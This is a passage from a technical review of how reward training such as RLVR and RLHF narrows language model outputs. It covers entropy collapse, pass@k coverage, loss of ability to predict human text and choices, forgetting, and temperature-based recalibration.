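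Anyone who knew the rewards and β could recover the base distribution from this optimum by multiplying each probability by exp(−rᵢ/β) and rescaling. The second answer would return to 0.3. The third, with a reward of 0, has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at the optimum. Ordinary 32-bit numbers lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and can't represent positive values much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so a slightly smaller β would make this probability round to zero. Storing its logarithm, about −101, postpones the problem. But in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, numbers of that size are 0.5 apart, so rounding alone can put the recovered value off by more than a quarter. Errors in the assumed rewards have a larger effect. With β at 0.01, misjudging a reward by 0.01 changes the result by a factor of 2.7. Real models don't sit exactly at the optimum, so nobody can apply the formula to them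 directly, but it shows that a policy can look almost deterministic without having lost the base model's information.

Other penalties, such as forward KL, narrow the policy less severely. Forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs instead of the trained model's, so the penalty is large if the trained model abandons anything the reference model often produces. Its optimum is pᵢ = β bᵢ/(λ − rᵢ), and with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and β at 0.01, the second answer keeps about 2.9%. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the best strategy can still take almost all the probability under this penalty. The share left for the others is at most β times their total base probability, divided by the smallest gap in reward between the best strategy and any other.

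These formulas also assume that the network can represent any distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests what happens when it can't, using bigram policies, which choose each token based only on the one before. Rewards were 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest, and β was 0.02. Across eight random base models, the trained policies produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time, but their average entropy fell to 0.23. They were also further from the target distribution than other bigram policies that the training could have reached. The bigram policy closest to the target in forward KL produced valid outputs only 43% of the time, so training reduced variety to exclude errors that such a simple model couldn't otherwise avoid. Large language models are far more flexible, but no one has shown that they are flexible enough to avoid this trade-off entirely.

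### How entropy falls in practice

Many developers of RLVR models drop the KL penalty. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code, by default without the penalty (β = 0). In every run, the average next-token entropy on training prompts dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. Averaged over runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps.

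Accuracy R and entropy H followed a simple curve,

R = −a·exp(H) + b

with two constants fitted for each model and dataset. The curve implies a ceiling: once entropy reaches zero, accuracy can't exceed b − a. Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy trades entropy for reward and stops improving when it runs out. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an approximate relation of the same form from the KL-penalty optimum, though only for a particular learning-rate schedule and a final policy that earns the maximum reward.

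To explain the fall, Cui and colleagues look at how one update changes the scores z from which the network computes its token probabilities. To a first approximation, the change in entropy is

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p, Δz)

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the current policy. Entropy falls if the update raises the scores of tokens that are already likely, and it rises if the update favours unlikely ones. Suppose that the three answers are single tokens and that each score changes by 0.1 times the token's advantage. If only the 50% answer is correct, entropy falls by about 0.017 nats. If only the 20% answer is correct, entropy rises by about 0.012.

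The first case is more common because base models are fairly well calibrated. Their likelier answers are right more often, so rewards for correct answers mostly go to tokens that already have high probabilities. Cui and colleagues found a high covariance early in training, which they attribute to this calibration. The covariance then declined but stayed mostly positive, so entropy kept falling. Calibration from pretraining is therefore part of why reward training can sharpen a model so quickly.

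Two later tests of the covariance formula got different results, probably because they put different quantities into it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports only weak correlations between the covariance terms and the actual changes in entropy. It used the covariance with advantages, which stand in for Δz only if the optimizer takes plain gradient steps, and the optimizers in real training don't. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) instead used the changes in the scores between successive checkpoints of 11 training runs. The formula then predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. The formula itself therefore seems sound, but the advantages alone don't determine how a real optimizer changes the scores.

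Clipping, which PPO and GRPO use, can also narrow a model's outputs. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, since the model produced the sample, the algorithm ignores further changes. A correct token at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, whereas a token at 90% can't rise by 20%, so the upper limit mainly holds back rare tokens. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) shows that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. Clipping can therefore make the collapse faster or slower, but entropy also collapses without it. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a single update per batch, so that the limits never applied. Its entropy still fell from about 0.25 to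 nearly zero, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps, almost exactly as in ordinary GRPO.

Random sampling can also lower entropy, even when the reward favours no answer. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, rewarded every sampled response equally, so that the average update was zero. Entropy still fell over many updates, even when every response received a reward of −1. A policy that starts at 50% for each of two answers might by chance move to 60% and 40%, or to 40% and 60%. Each answer's average probability over the two cases is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in both. Each update starts from the probabilities the last one produced, so these random changes accumulate, and chance determines which answer survives. Methods that reduce the noise in reinforcement learning updates slowed the fall in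 entropy.

Changing the algorithm can prevent most of the collapse. Cui and colleagues tried KL-Cov, which applies a KL penalty only to the tokens with the largest covariances. According to *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their code in the verl training library, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than the GRPO baseline's plateau. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The ceiling b − a is therefore a property of one way of training, not of the base model.

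### Fewer errors or fewer correct answers

A fall in entropy may only mean that a model makes fewer mistakes. Huang and colleagues split the entropy of whole responses to make this visible. If a model answers a question correctly with probability ρ, then

H = h(ρ) + ρ·H(correct) + (1 − ρ)·H(wrong)

where h(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) is the uncertainty about whether the response will be right, and the other two entropies measure the variety within the correct and the wrong responses.

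In the example with two correct answers, ρ starts at 0.8, so h(ρ) is 0.50 nats. The entropy among the correct answers is 0.66 nats, which contributes 0.8 × 0.66 = 0.53. There is only one wrong answer, so it adds no further entropy, and the total is 1.03 nats. At the KL-penalty optimum, ρ is almost 1 and h(ρ) is almost zero, but the entropy among the correct answers is still 0.66 nats. Total entropy fell only because accuracy rose. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.9, by contrast, the entropy between the first two answers collapses.

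Huang and colleagues found that wrong responses were usually several times more varied than correct ones. Replacing wrong responses with correct ones therefore lowers total entropy even if the variety within each group stays the same. This explains part of the close relation between entropy and accuracy in Cui and colleagues' experiments, but it can't explain a loss of variety among the correct responses.

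Huang and colleagues then applied a KL penalty only to the relative probabilities of correct responses, so the model was not penalized for abandoning wrong ones. In GRPO training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this kept correct responses about as varied as an ordinary KL penalty did, with higher accuracy. Models trained without any penalty did better on problems like those in training but collapsed severely on Apex 2025, a much harder set.

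Yu and colleagues compared six RLVR algorithms on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that total entropy didn't track performance. GTPO, a variant of GRPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet accuracy on MATH500 rose from 48.6% to 61.0% in the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% in the larger. The 3-billion-parameter model with the best average over five benchmarks was among those with the least entropy. Cui and colleagues' curve may describe a single run well, but it can't be used to compare algorithms.

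Yu and colleagues also grouped valid solutions by mathematical strategy and computed the effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy over groups. Every algorithm reduced this number, but the trained models kept 84% to 99.9% of the base model's value. Even GTPO, which left almost no token entropy, kept about 84% to 86%. The experiment used one model family and one random seed, and trained only LoRA weights, so longer training of the full network could reduce the number further.

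### Where in post-training the variety disappears

Reinforcement learning is often the last of several training stages, and an earlier stage may already have narrowed the outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces output diversity through the training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. The Think lineage learns to reason at length before answering, while the Instruct lineage answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

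The researchers sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, removed any reasoning before the final answer, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning by the average distance between their numerical representations. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
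| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The SFT data probably explain much of the difference. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples, all written by two other models. Instruct started from the Think model as it stood after SFT, and a second round of SFT on more varied sources restored some of the lost diversity. DPO then removed much of it again. Karouzos and colleagues describe the link to the data as an association, since the lineages also differ in other ways.

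The small loss of diversity in the RL-Zero models doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. They answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, so the training had changed little on this task. In the Instruct lineage, reinforcement learning removed diversity equal to 37% of the base model's on GSM8K, though its average effect across all tasks was small. SFT and DPO may also have left little diversity for reinforcement learning to remove.

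Turning off the Think models' reasoning made them less accurate but didn't restore the variety of their answers, so the narrowing is in the weights and not an effect of reasoning before the answer. On creative writing, the Think model's stories used a wider range of word sequences than the base model's but were much more alike in content.

How much of the drop in diversity is a real loss depends on the task. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 83% of the drop remained on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as word limits. In mathematics, 57% to 64% remained. On two sets of short programming problems, 38% and less than 10% remained, so most of the variety lost there was among incorrect outputs.

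A model's outputs can narrow as it becomes more accurate, as results on GSM8K show. With 16 attempts per question, the base model and all the trained models solve 94% to 97% of the questions. Taking the most common of the 16 answers raises the base model's accuracy by 24 points, but the Think model's by only 0.4, because its 16 answers are almost always the same. Post-training made the model reliable on questions that the base model could already solve, but it also made further samples nearly useless.

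### What many attempts reveal

Pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, can test whether a trained model still finds answers it now rarely gives. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 99% and 0.01%. Average accuracy rises from 26% to 49.5%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 51%, because the trained model has only about a 2.5% chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts.

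*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. RLVR models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models they were trained from overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RLVR version at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily declined.

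A model that tries often enough can reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check for this, the researchers read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the RLVR model had one for 23 of 25. The results were similar for code, where it is hard to pass a set of tests by guessing.

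Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes the model better at sampling solutions it already had and adds no new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve almost all the problems that the RLVR model could solve. In a further test on only two problems, the RLVR model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, comparable to the solutions the base model was most likely to write.

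Low entropy explains only part of the decline. When the researchers raised the RLVR model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. So the training had changed which solutions were likely, as well as how concentrated the probability was on the top ones. A KL penalty with β at 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is the opposite of what the ideal optimum would suggest. A weak penalty in a finite training run need not preserve the base model's ratios.

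Later studies show that the result depends on the algorithm and the data. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three models on GSM8K and found that GRPO scored below the starting model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. They also tried evolution strategies, which make small random changes to the weights and move towards those that earn more reward. With the same kind of reward and an equal amount of computation, this raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32, though GRPO raised pass@1 more. Training with a reward for correct answers therefore doesn't necessarily reduce a model's coverage.

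Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared GRPO with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions after seeing one of its correct solutions. The solution it sees is usually a common one and makes similar solutions more likely, so this method favours common solutions even at its theoretical optimum. On a task of finding paths through a graph, extra attempts helped the GRPO models much more than the self-distilled ones. On graphs where some of the easy routes were missing, the self-distilled models failed completely. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded groups of actions, GRPO kept both groups with any KL penalty above zero, while self-distillation kept only one at every penalty strength.

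In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, training barely changed coverage in most cases. The 3-billion-parameter base model had a pass@64 of 92.8% on MATH500. Four of the six algorithms raised it to between 93.0% and 93.6%, or one to four more problems, while GTPO lowered it to 85.6%. The larger base model had a pass@64 of 94.8%, which one algorithm matched and none exceeded. Models that kept more solution strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, but this correlation is based on only six models of one size and five of the other.

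Ordinary RLVR has trouble extending coverage because the model learns only from its own samples. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no successful solution to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument and proposes ordering the training problems into a curriculum to get past the limit. It counts a model's capacity as expanded if the model solves problems that the base model couldn't solve with the same large number of attempts. Distillation from a stronger model also meets this standard, since in Yue and colleagues' tests a distilled model had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested.

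### Unsampled or unavailable

A success within k attempts proves that the model can still produce the answer, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't. If none of 256 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be 1%, and a problem that the base model solved 2% of the time would then need about twice as many attempts as before. If the rate has fallen to one in a million, pass@256 can't distinguish it from zero. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so no answer becomes impossible, and Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. It is therefore more useful to ask how much harder an answer has become to reach, and pass@k can measure this only within the number of samples that researchers can draw.

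The decline in pass@k in some models is still good evidence that post-training has made certain correct answers harder to sample, but it isn't evidence that the knowledge behind them is gone. A different prompt might bring them back, or the network might still recognize a solution that it almost never writes. A high pass@k doesn't show that the base model's probabilities have survived, because a model needs only one success per problem and may have changed all the ratios between its answers. Pass@k also doesn't measure what the model has learned about wrong answers. The base model in the example gave 20% to a wrong answer, which may have been an accurate forecast of how often people make that mistake. A trained model could lose this forecast entirely and still have a perfect pass@k.

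## Do reward-trained models predict other people's text and behaviour worse?

Pretraining teaches a base model to predict many kinds of writers, including people who make mistakes, change their minds or write badly. Reward training does not score a model on how well it predicts them. If reward training destroys predictive knowledge, the damage should appear when a trained model has to predict text it would not write or choices it would not make.

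### Perplexity on human text

Li and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on two families of open models, Llama 2 and OLMo. They measured the perplexity of the base models and their RLHF-trained versions on nine text collections. Three resembled pretraining data (Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers), two were news and papers newer than the models, one was instructions with responses, and three were conversations with assistants. The RLHF models consistently predicted the text worse than their base models did.

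We would expect RLHF models to predict web pages and news worse, because RLHF trains them to write something else. It is more surprising that they also predict conversations worse, since conversations are closest to what they learned to produce. But a model can be good at writing its own replies without being good at predicting what users and other assistants write.

An average over a whole collection also hides large differences between kinds of text. *BehaviorBox* (2025) presents a method for finding kinds of words and contexts that one model predicts better than another. Perplexity was more than 4 points higher for Llama 2 7B Chat than for its base model, and nearly 3 points higher for a version of OLMo 7B trained with DPO than for its base model. But the chat model predicted 17 of the 26 kinds of text that separated the two Llama models better than the base model did, including several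 features of narrative style and web markup. The base model was better at source attributions and archival formatting. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few kinds of text that become very hard to predict can outweigh improvements on many others.

Li and colleagues tested whether RLHF had changed how models rank possible next tokens, as well as the probabilities they assign. They used the Shannon game, which counts a model's wrong guesses before the right one, on LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages in which the model has to predict the last word. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model made 7.62 wrong guesses on average, and its RLHF version made 9.99. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the averages were 6.18 and 8.64. Changing the temperature can't correct ranking errors because it doesn't change the order of the tokens.

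But the larger model's first guess was right almost as often as its base model's, for 66.5% of the last words compared with 67.6%. Assuming that exact matches took no wrong guesses, the RLHF model ranked about 26 wrong tokens above the right one in the passages it missed, and the base model about 19. So in this model, RLHF mostly damaged the ranking of less likely words, which matter for forecasting but rarely for choosing the best continuation. In the smaller model, exact matches fell much more, from 68.4% to 56.7%.

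Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection. The RLHF models still predicted the text worse, even when it was conversation. They conclude only that recovering the lost ability is not trivial. They do not report the training budget, so the run may have been too short to close the gap. Measuring the gap repeatedly during a longer run would be more informative. If the gap closed after very little text, RLHF would probably have changed how the model used its knowledge more than it erased that knowledge.

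### Certain of their own text, uncertain of everyone else's

RLHF made the models much more certain of their own text but, by one measure, slightly less certain of other people's. Li and colleagues found that when the RLHF models continued text they had generated themselves, their top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For the base models, the average was well below 0.7 on both human text and their own. The researchers also counted how many tokens had a probability above 10⁻⁸ at each step, where fewer meant more certainty. The RLHF models had far fewer such tokens than the base models on their own text, but slightly more on human text.

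RLHF trains a model on its own responses, so its probabilities change most in the contexts that these responses create, and its predictions on human text change mainly as a side effect. The distributions on human text are about as wide as before RLHF, so the higher perplexity there is more likely to come from some of the probability moving to the wrong tokens than from overconfidence. The Shannon game also suggests this. However, counting tokens is a crude way to measure width, because the count depends on extremely unlikely tokens and is insensitive to how the top few divide the probability.

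Part of the certainty comes from repeated phrases. Li and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's responses to a prompt. The RLHF models shared far more long phrases between responses than the base models did, even when the sampling settings gave both a similar overall variety of wording. Li and colleagues call these phrases anchor spans and argue that an agent needs them to plan a long text. If they are right, some loss of predictive ability is unavoidable.

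Li and colleagues also used linear probes, simple formulas that estimate something from a network's internal activations, to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one. They applied the probes to layer 28 of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Probes on the base model predicted the RLHF model's text better than probes on the RLHF model predicted the base model's. Li and colleagues suggest that the RLHF model may contain a subset of the base model's information. But the two sets of probes predicted different texts, and the RLHF model's text is easier for any predictor. A fairer test would have probes on both models predict the same human text.

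Newer models show a similar asymmetry. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) gave models the beginnings of short stories from *The New Yorker* and compared each model's log loss on the story's actual next sentence with its loss on its own continuation of the same length. For base models, the loss on the actual sentence was typically 2.1 to 2.3 times the loss on their own continuation. After instruction tuning, the ratio rose from 2.20 to 3.30 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and from 2.21 to 3.90 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. It fell slightly for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, so post-training doesn't always raise the ratio.

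The ratio can rise even if a model predicts human writing as well as before. If Gemma's loss on its own text fell by 43% and its loss on human text stayed the same, the ratio would rise from 2.21 to 3.90. When Sui had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct score the human sentences and Gemma's continuations, the ratio was only about 1.14, so most of the gap came from how well Gemma predicts its own writing.

### Predicting what people choose

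Psychology experiments test more directly whether post-trained models have become worse at predicting people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions, the material the participant saw and every response in the session. In one experiment, participants judged whether compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words.

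Binz and colleagues measured the log loss of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models on each human response, given the transcript up to that point. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average gap in Cohen's d, the difference between two average losses divided by the standard deviation of the losses, was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Both effects are small. If the losses of both models followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.14 would mean that a randomly chosen loss from the reasoning model exceeded one from the base model about 54% of the time.

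The gap has grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. So the early RLHF models that Li and colleagues tested are not the only ones that predict worse. However, the base models improved over the same generations, and this alone would widen the gap if the post-trained models stayed the same.

People's choices vary, so a model could have a high log loss just because it is overconfident. Suppose people choose option A 70% of the time. A model that gives A a probability of 70% has a log loss of 0.61, and one that gives it 99% has a log loss of 1.39. Both have the same accuracy, because both rank A first. Binz and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on experiments with discrete choices. The post-trained models were less accurate too, so they must sometimes have ranked the wrong choice first. Overconfidence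 can't explain that, though it may still account for part of the gap in log loss.

The prompt format doesn't explain the gap either. Binz and colleagues gave every model plain transcripts, and the instruction-tuned models did even worse with their usual chat formats. Adding a participant's age, nationality, education and other details barely changed the predictions of either kind of model. The post-trained models fell furthest behind their base models on language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that reasoning training replaces the heuristics and biases behind human answers with correct reasoning, which would make a model more useful but less like the people it has to predict.

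Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a much larger difference in games with several rounds. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, price negotiation, persuasion and repeated matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. They scored each model by the correlation between the probability it gave a choice and what people did. The base model scored higher in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. It also scored higher about five times as often as the post-trained model when both received the same format, whether that was plain text or the post-trained model's chat format.

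When a prompt told the models to predict what a human would do in bargaining and negotiation, the base models still predicted better than the post-trained ones in 105 of 108 comparisons. This is evidence against the idea that a post-trained model answers as itself only because it hasn't been told to imitate a person. Examples, further training or access to the activations might still recover the better predictions.

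The result reversed when there was no history to learn from. Post-trained models predicted people's choices better than base models did in 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Even in bargaining, they won 61 to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. In single-round games, people's choices correlated fairly well with game theory's equilibrium predictions, and the post-trained models' probabilities were closer to these predictions than the base models'.

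Shapira and colleagues conclude that the relevant knowledge survives, because general forgetting would have made post-trained models worse everywhere. The reversal rules out uniform damage, but training could still have erased knowledge of how people retaliate or build trust while improving knowledge of textbook games. Alternatively, a base model may be better at continuing the pattern of a particular person's play, which the transcript includes from the second round onwards. In that case, post-training would have weakened the use of evidence in the prompt more than any stored knowledge about people. The same explanation could apply to Psych-201, whose prompts also include the whole session so far. Comparing first and later responses in each session would help test it.

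Post-training can also improve the prediction of people. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on experiments from Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Binz and colleagues tested it on new tasks and found that it predicted human responses better, with an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), twice the size of the average decline in reasoning models. Centaur learned from new human data, so its results can't show what an ordinary post-trained model has kept. But its success on unfamiliar tasks shows that the damage depends on what the model is trained to do and doesn't inevitably follow from changing a base model's weights.

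### Facts forgotten and gained

A model could become worse at predicting people while still knowing the facts. Average accuracy is a poor test of whether a model has forgotten facts, because newly correct answers can offset forgotten ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore tracked individual multiple-choice questions across nearly 30 combinations of models and training. A question counts as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly after it, and as gained if the reverse happened. The researchers subtracted an estimate of the changes due to guessing.

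The table gives their results for several models as percentages of all questions, with forgotten questions first and gained questions second.

| Change | Training | All | Culture | Liberal arts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B to Coder | More pretraining, mostly on code | 6.4 / 5.1 | 8.8 / 5.6 | 5.2 / 2.1 | 7.8 / 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B to Instruct | Instruction tuning | 6.7 / 8.2 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 4.5 / 15.9 |
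| Llama 3.1 8B to Instruct | Instruction tuning | 10.8 / 11.4 | 25.3 / 3.9 | 7.6 / 9.8 | 7.3 / 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B to QwQ | Reasoning, from base | 5.4 / 10.3 | 15.7 / 2.9 | 3.1 / 6.3 | 1.5 / 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B to Instruct | Reasoning, from base | 21.4 / 6.7 | 27.0 / 3.4 | 23.7 / 5.0 | 13.1 / 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct to s1.1 | Reasoning, little data | 3.9 / 6.2 | 7.5 / 4.6 | 3.9 / 5.0 | 3.2 / 9.4 |

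Most models gained at least as much as they forgot, especially in mathematics. Training the 32-billion-parameter base model for reasoning caused no more forgetting overall than instruction tuning did. Further pretraining on code, which still minimized log loss, caused about as much forgetting, so forgetting of this size is not unique to training for reward.

The "culture" category consists of only two tasks, one about sport and one about recommending films, so its high figures don't show that models forgot a fifth of what they knew about culture. "Liberal arts" is a better guide to factual knowledge because it covers exam questions in subjects such as history, law and geography. QwQ forgot 3.1% of these questions and gained 6.3%.

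The correction for guessing is also too small when a model knows many of the answers. Suppose a model knows 73.3% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, so it scores 80%. If it takes the test again with the same knowledge and fresh guesses, it will get 26.7% × ¼ × ¾ = 5% of the questions right the first time and wrong the second. Harmon and colleagues' formula multiplies the share of lucky guesses, 6.7%, by the error rate on the whole second test, 20%, and so subtracts only 1.3% from that 5%. The resulting estimate would be that the model had forgotten 3.7% of the questions, when it had forgotten none.

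A model may often repeat its guesses. Further reinforcement learning seems to have changed INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, very little, and its forgetting score was only 1.3%. The bias could be larger for models that training changed more, so low scores for these models may be mostly noise.

High scores can have other causes. The Qwen2.5-Math model in the table, whose developers used GRPO, often ignored the requested answer format and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Models trained on code put their answers inside programs or gave a number where the test required a letter. When Harmon and colleagues used a chat format to test models with more code pretraining, forgetting appeared large, but it was much smaller when worked examples showed the models how to answer. They note that their scores may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge rather than a loss of it.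 The same applies to gains, since a base model may fail a question only because the prompt doesn't suit it.

Instruction tuning doesn't generally make models worse at answering direct questions about statistical distributions. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests what models know about real-world distributions. In all six pairs of models, the instruction-tuned version did at least as well overall as the base model, though Gemma 3 and DeepSeek did worse on some individual tasks after tuning. A model can therefore know how common something is without using that frequency as the probability of its next token.

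### Is reinforcement learning responsible?

The comparisons of text and human choices mostly used models that had gone through several kinds of training, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Harmon and colleagues also grouped SFT and reinforcement learning together in their analysis of reasoning models, because the two showed similar patterns of forgetting.

Controlled experiments suggest that SFT often causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared four ways of training on science questions. GRPO and a simpler method that used only correct samples were on-policy, so the model learned from its own current samples. SFT and a preference method used fixed data. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence from the base model, and they preserved more prior knowledge. In both SFT and reinforcement learning,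 this divergence, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reinforcement learning's lower forgetting to on-policy data rather than to the KL penalty or the way the algorithm computes advantages. Models trained with SFT also forgot much less when they generated new training examples at every pass through the data, but examples from the starting model alone were not enough. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that a model already gives, so it can often solve a new task with a small change to the model, while SFT on responses from another source may require a much larger one.

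Yet reward training on its own can make a model worse at predicting text that it no longer writes. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) measured the perplexity of a base model's original solutions during RLVR and found that it rose for both correct and incorrect ones. The reward should make incorrect solutions less likely, but the rise for correct ones shows that the model also became worse at predicting valid approaches it no longer favoured. These solutions came from the base model, so the result can't be applied directly to human writing. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 went through reinforcement learning without any SFT, so comparing their perplexity on human text and their log loss on Psych-201 with those of the Olmo 3 base model would show more cleanly how much damage reward training does by itself.

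## Can the base model's probabilities be recovered from the trained model?

A trained model that predicts text or people worse than its base model may still contain the information that made the base model's predictions better. Researchers have tried to recover this information with methods that add anything from a single number to thousands of labelled answers. The less a method adds, the more its success suggests that the information was already in the trained model.

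### A single temperature

The smallest correction is a temperature, a single number that divides the scores behind a model's probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) examined an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF. The assistant's calibration looked very poor, but a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired it on three separate evaluations.

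Dividing the scores by a temperature T is the same as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to 1. A temperature can therefore exactly reverse training that has raised every probability to a power. Suppose a base model gives two answers 0.7 and 0.3, and training raises both to the power 2.5. The first answer then has a probability of

0.7^2.5 / (0.7^2.5 + 0.3^2.5) = 0.410 / (0.410 + 0.049) = 0.89

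and the second has 0.11. A temperature of 2.5 raises these to the power 0.4, which restores 0.7 and 0.3 exactly.

Reward training can act roughly like raising the base model's probabilities to a power. At the optimum, training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r/β) and then normalizes, where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0. If the base model is calibrated and can't tell the questions in a group apart, an answer with probability b earns an average reward of b. With two possible answers and β = ⅓, training turns 0.7 into 0.89 and 0.9 into 0.99. A temperature of 2.5 brings these back to 0.69 and 0.86, so a single temperature removes most of the error but leaves some at high confidence.

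A single temperature can't add information about which questions are hard, so the assistant's scores must still have separated likely answers from unlikely ones in roughly the right proportions. Kadavath and colleagues add that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

The temperature can be chosen without labelled answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, choose the one that brings the trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. They use only questions on which both models pick the same answer. When the models disagree, the base model may give the trained model's answer less than an equal share of the probability. The closest match is then an infinite temperature, which makes all options equally likely. With a separate temperature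 for each MMLU subject, this method cut the ECE of Gemma 3 12B Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.8% for temperatures fitted to labelled answers.

Luo and colleagues also used a base model from Google to recalibrate OpenAI's GPT-4o, which reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 21.2% to 7.0%. The Google model provided an outside estimate of how hard the questions were overall, but the differences in confidence between questions still came from GPT-4o.

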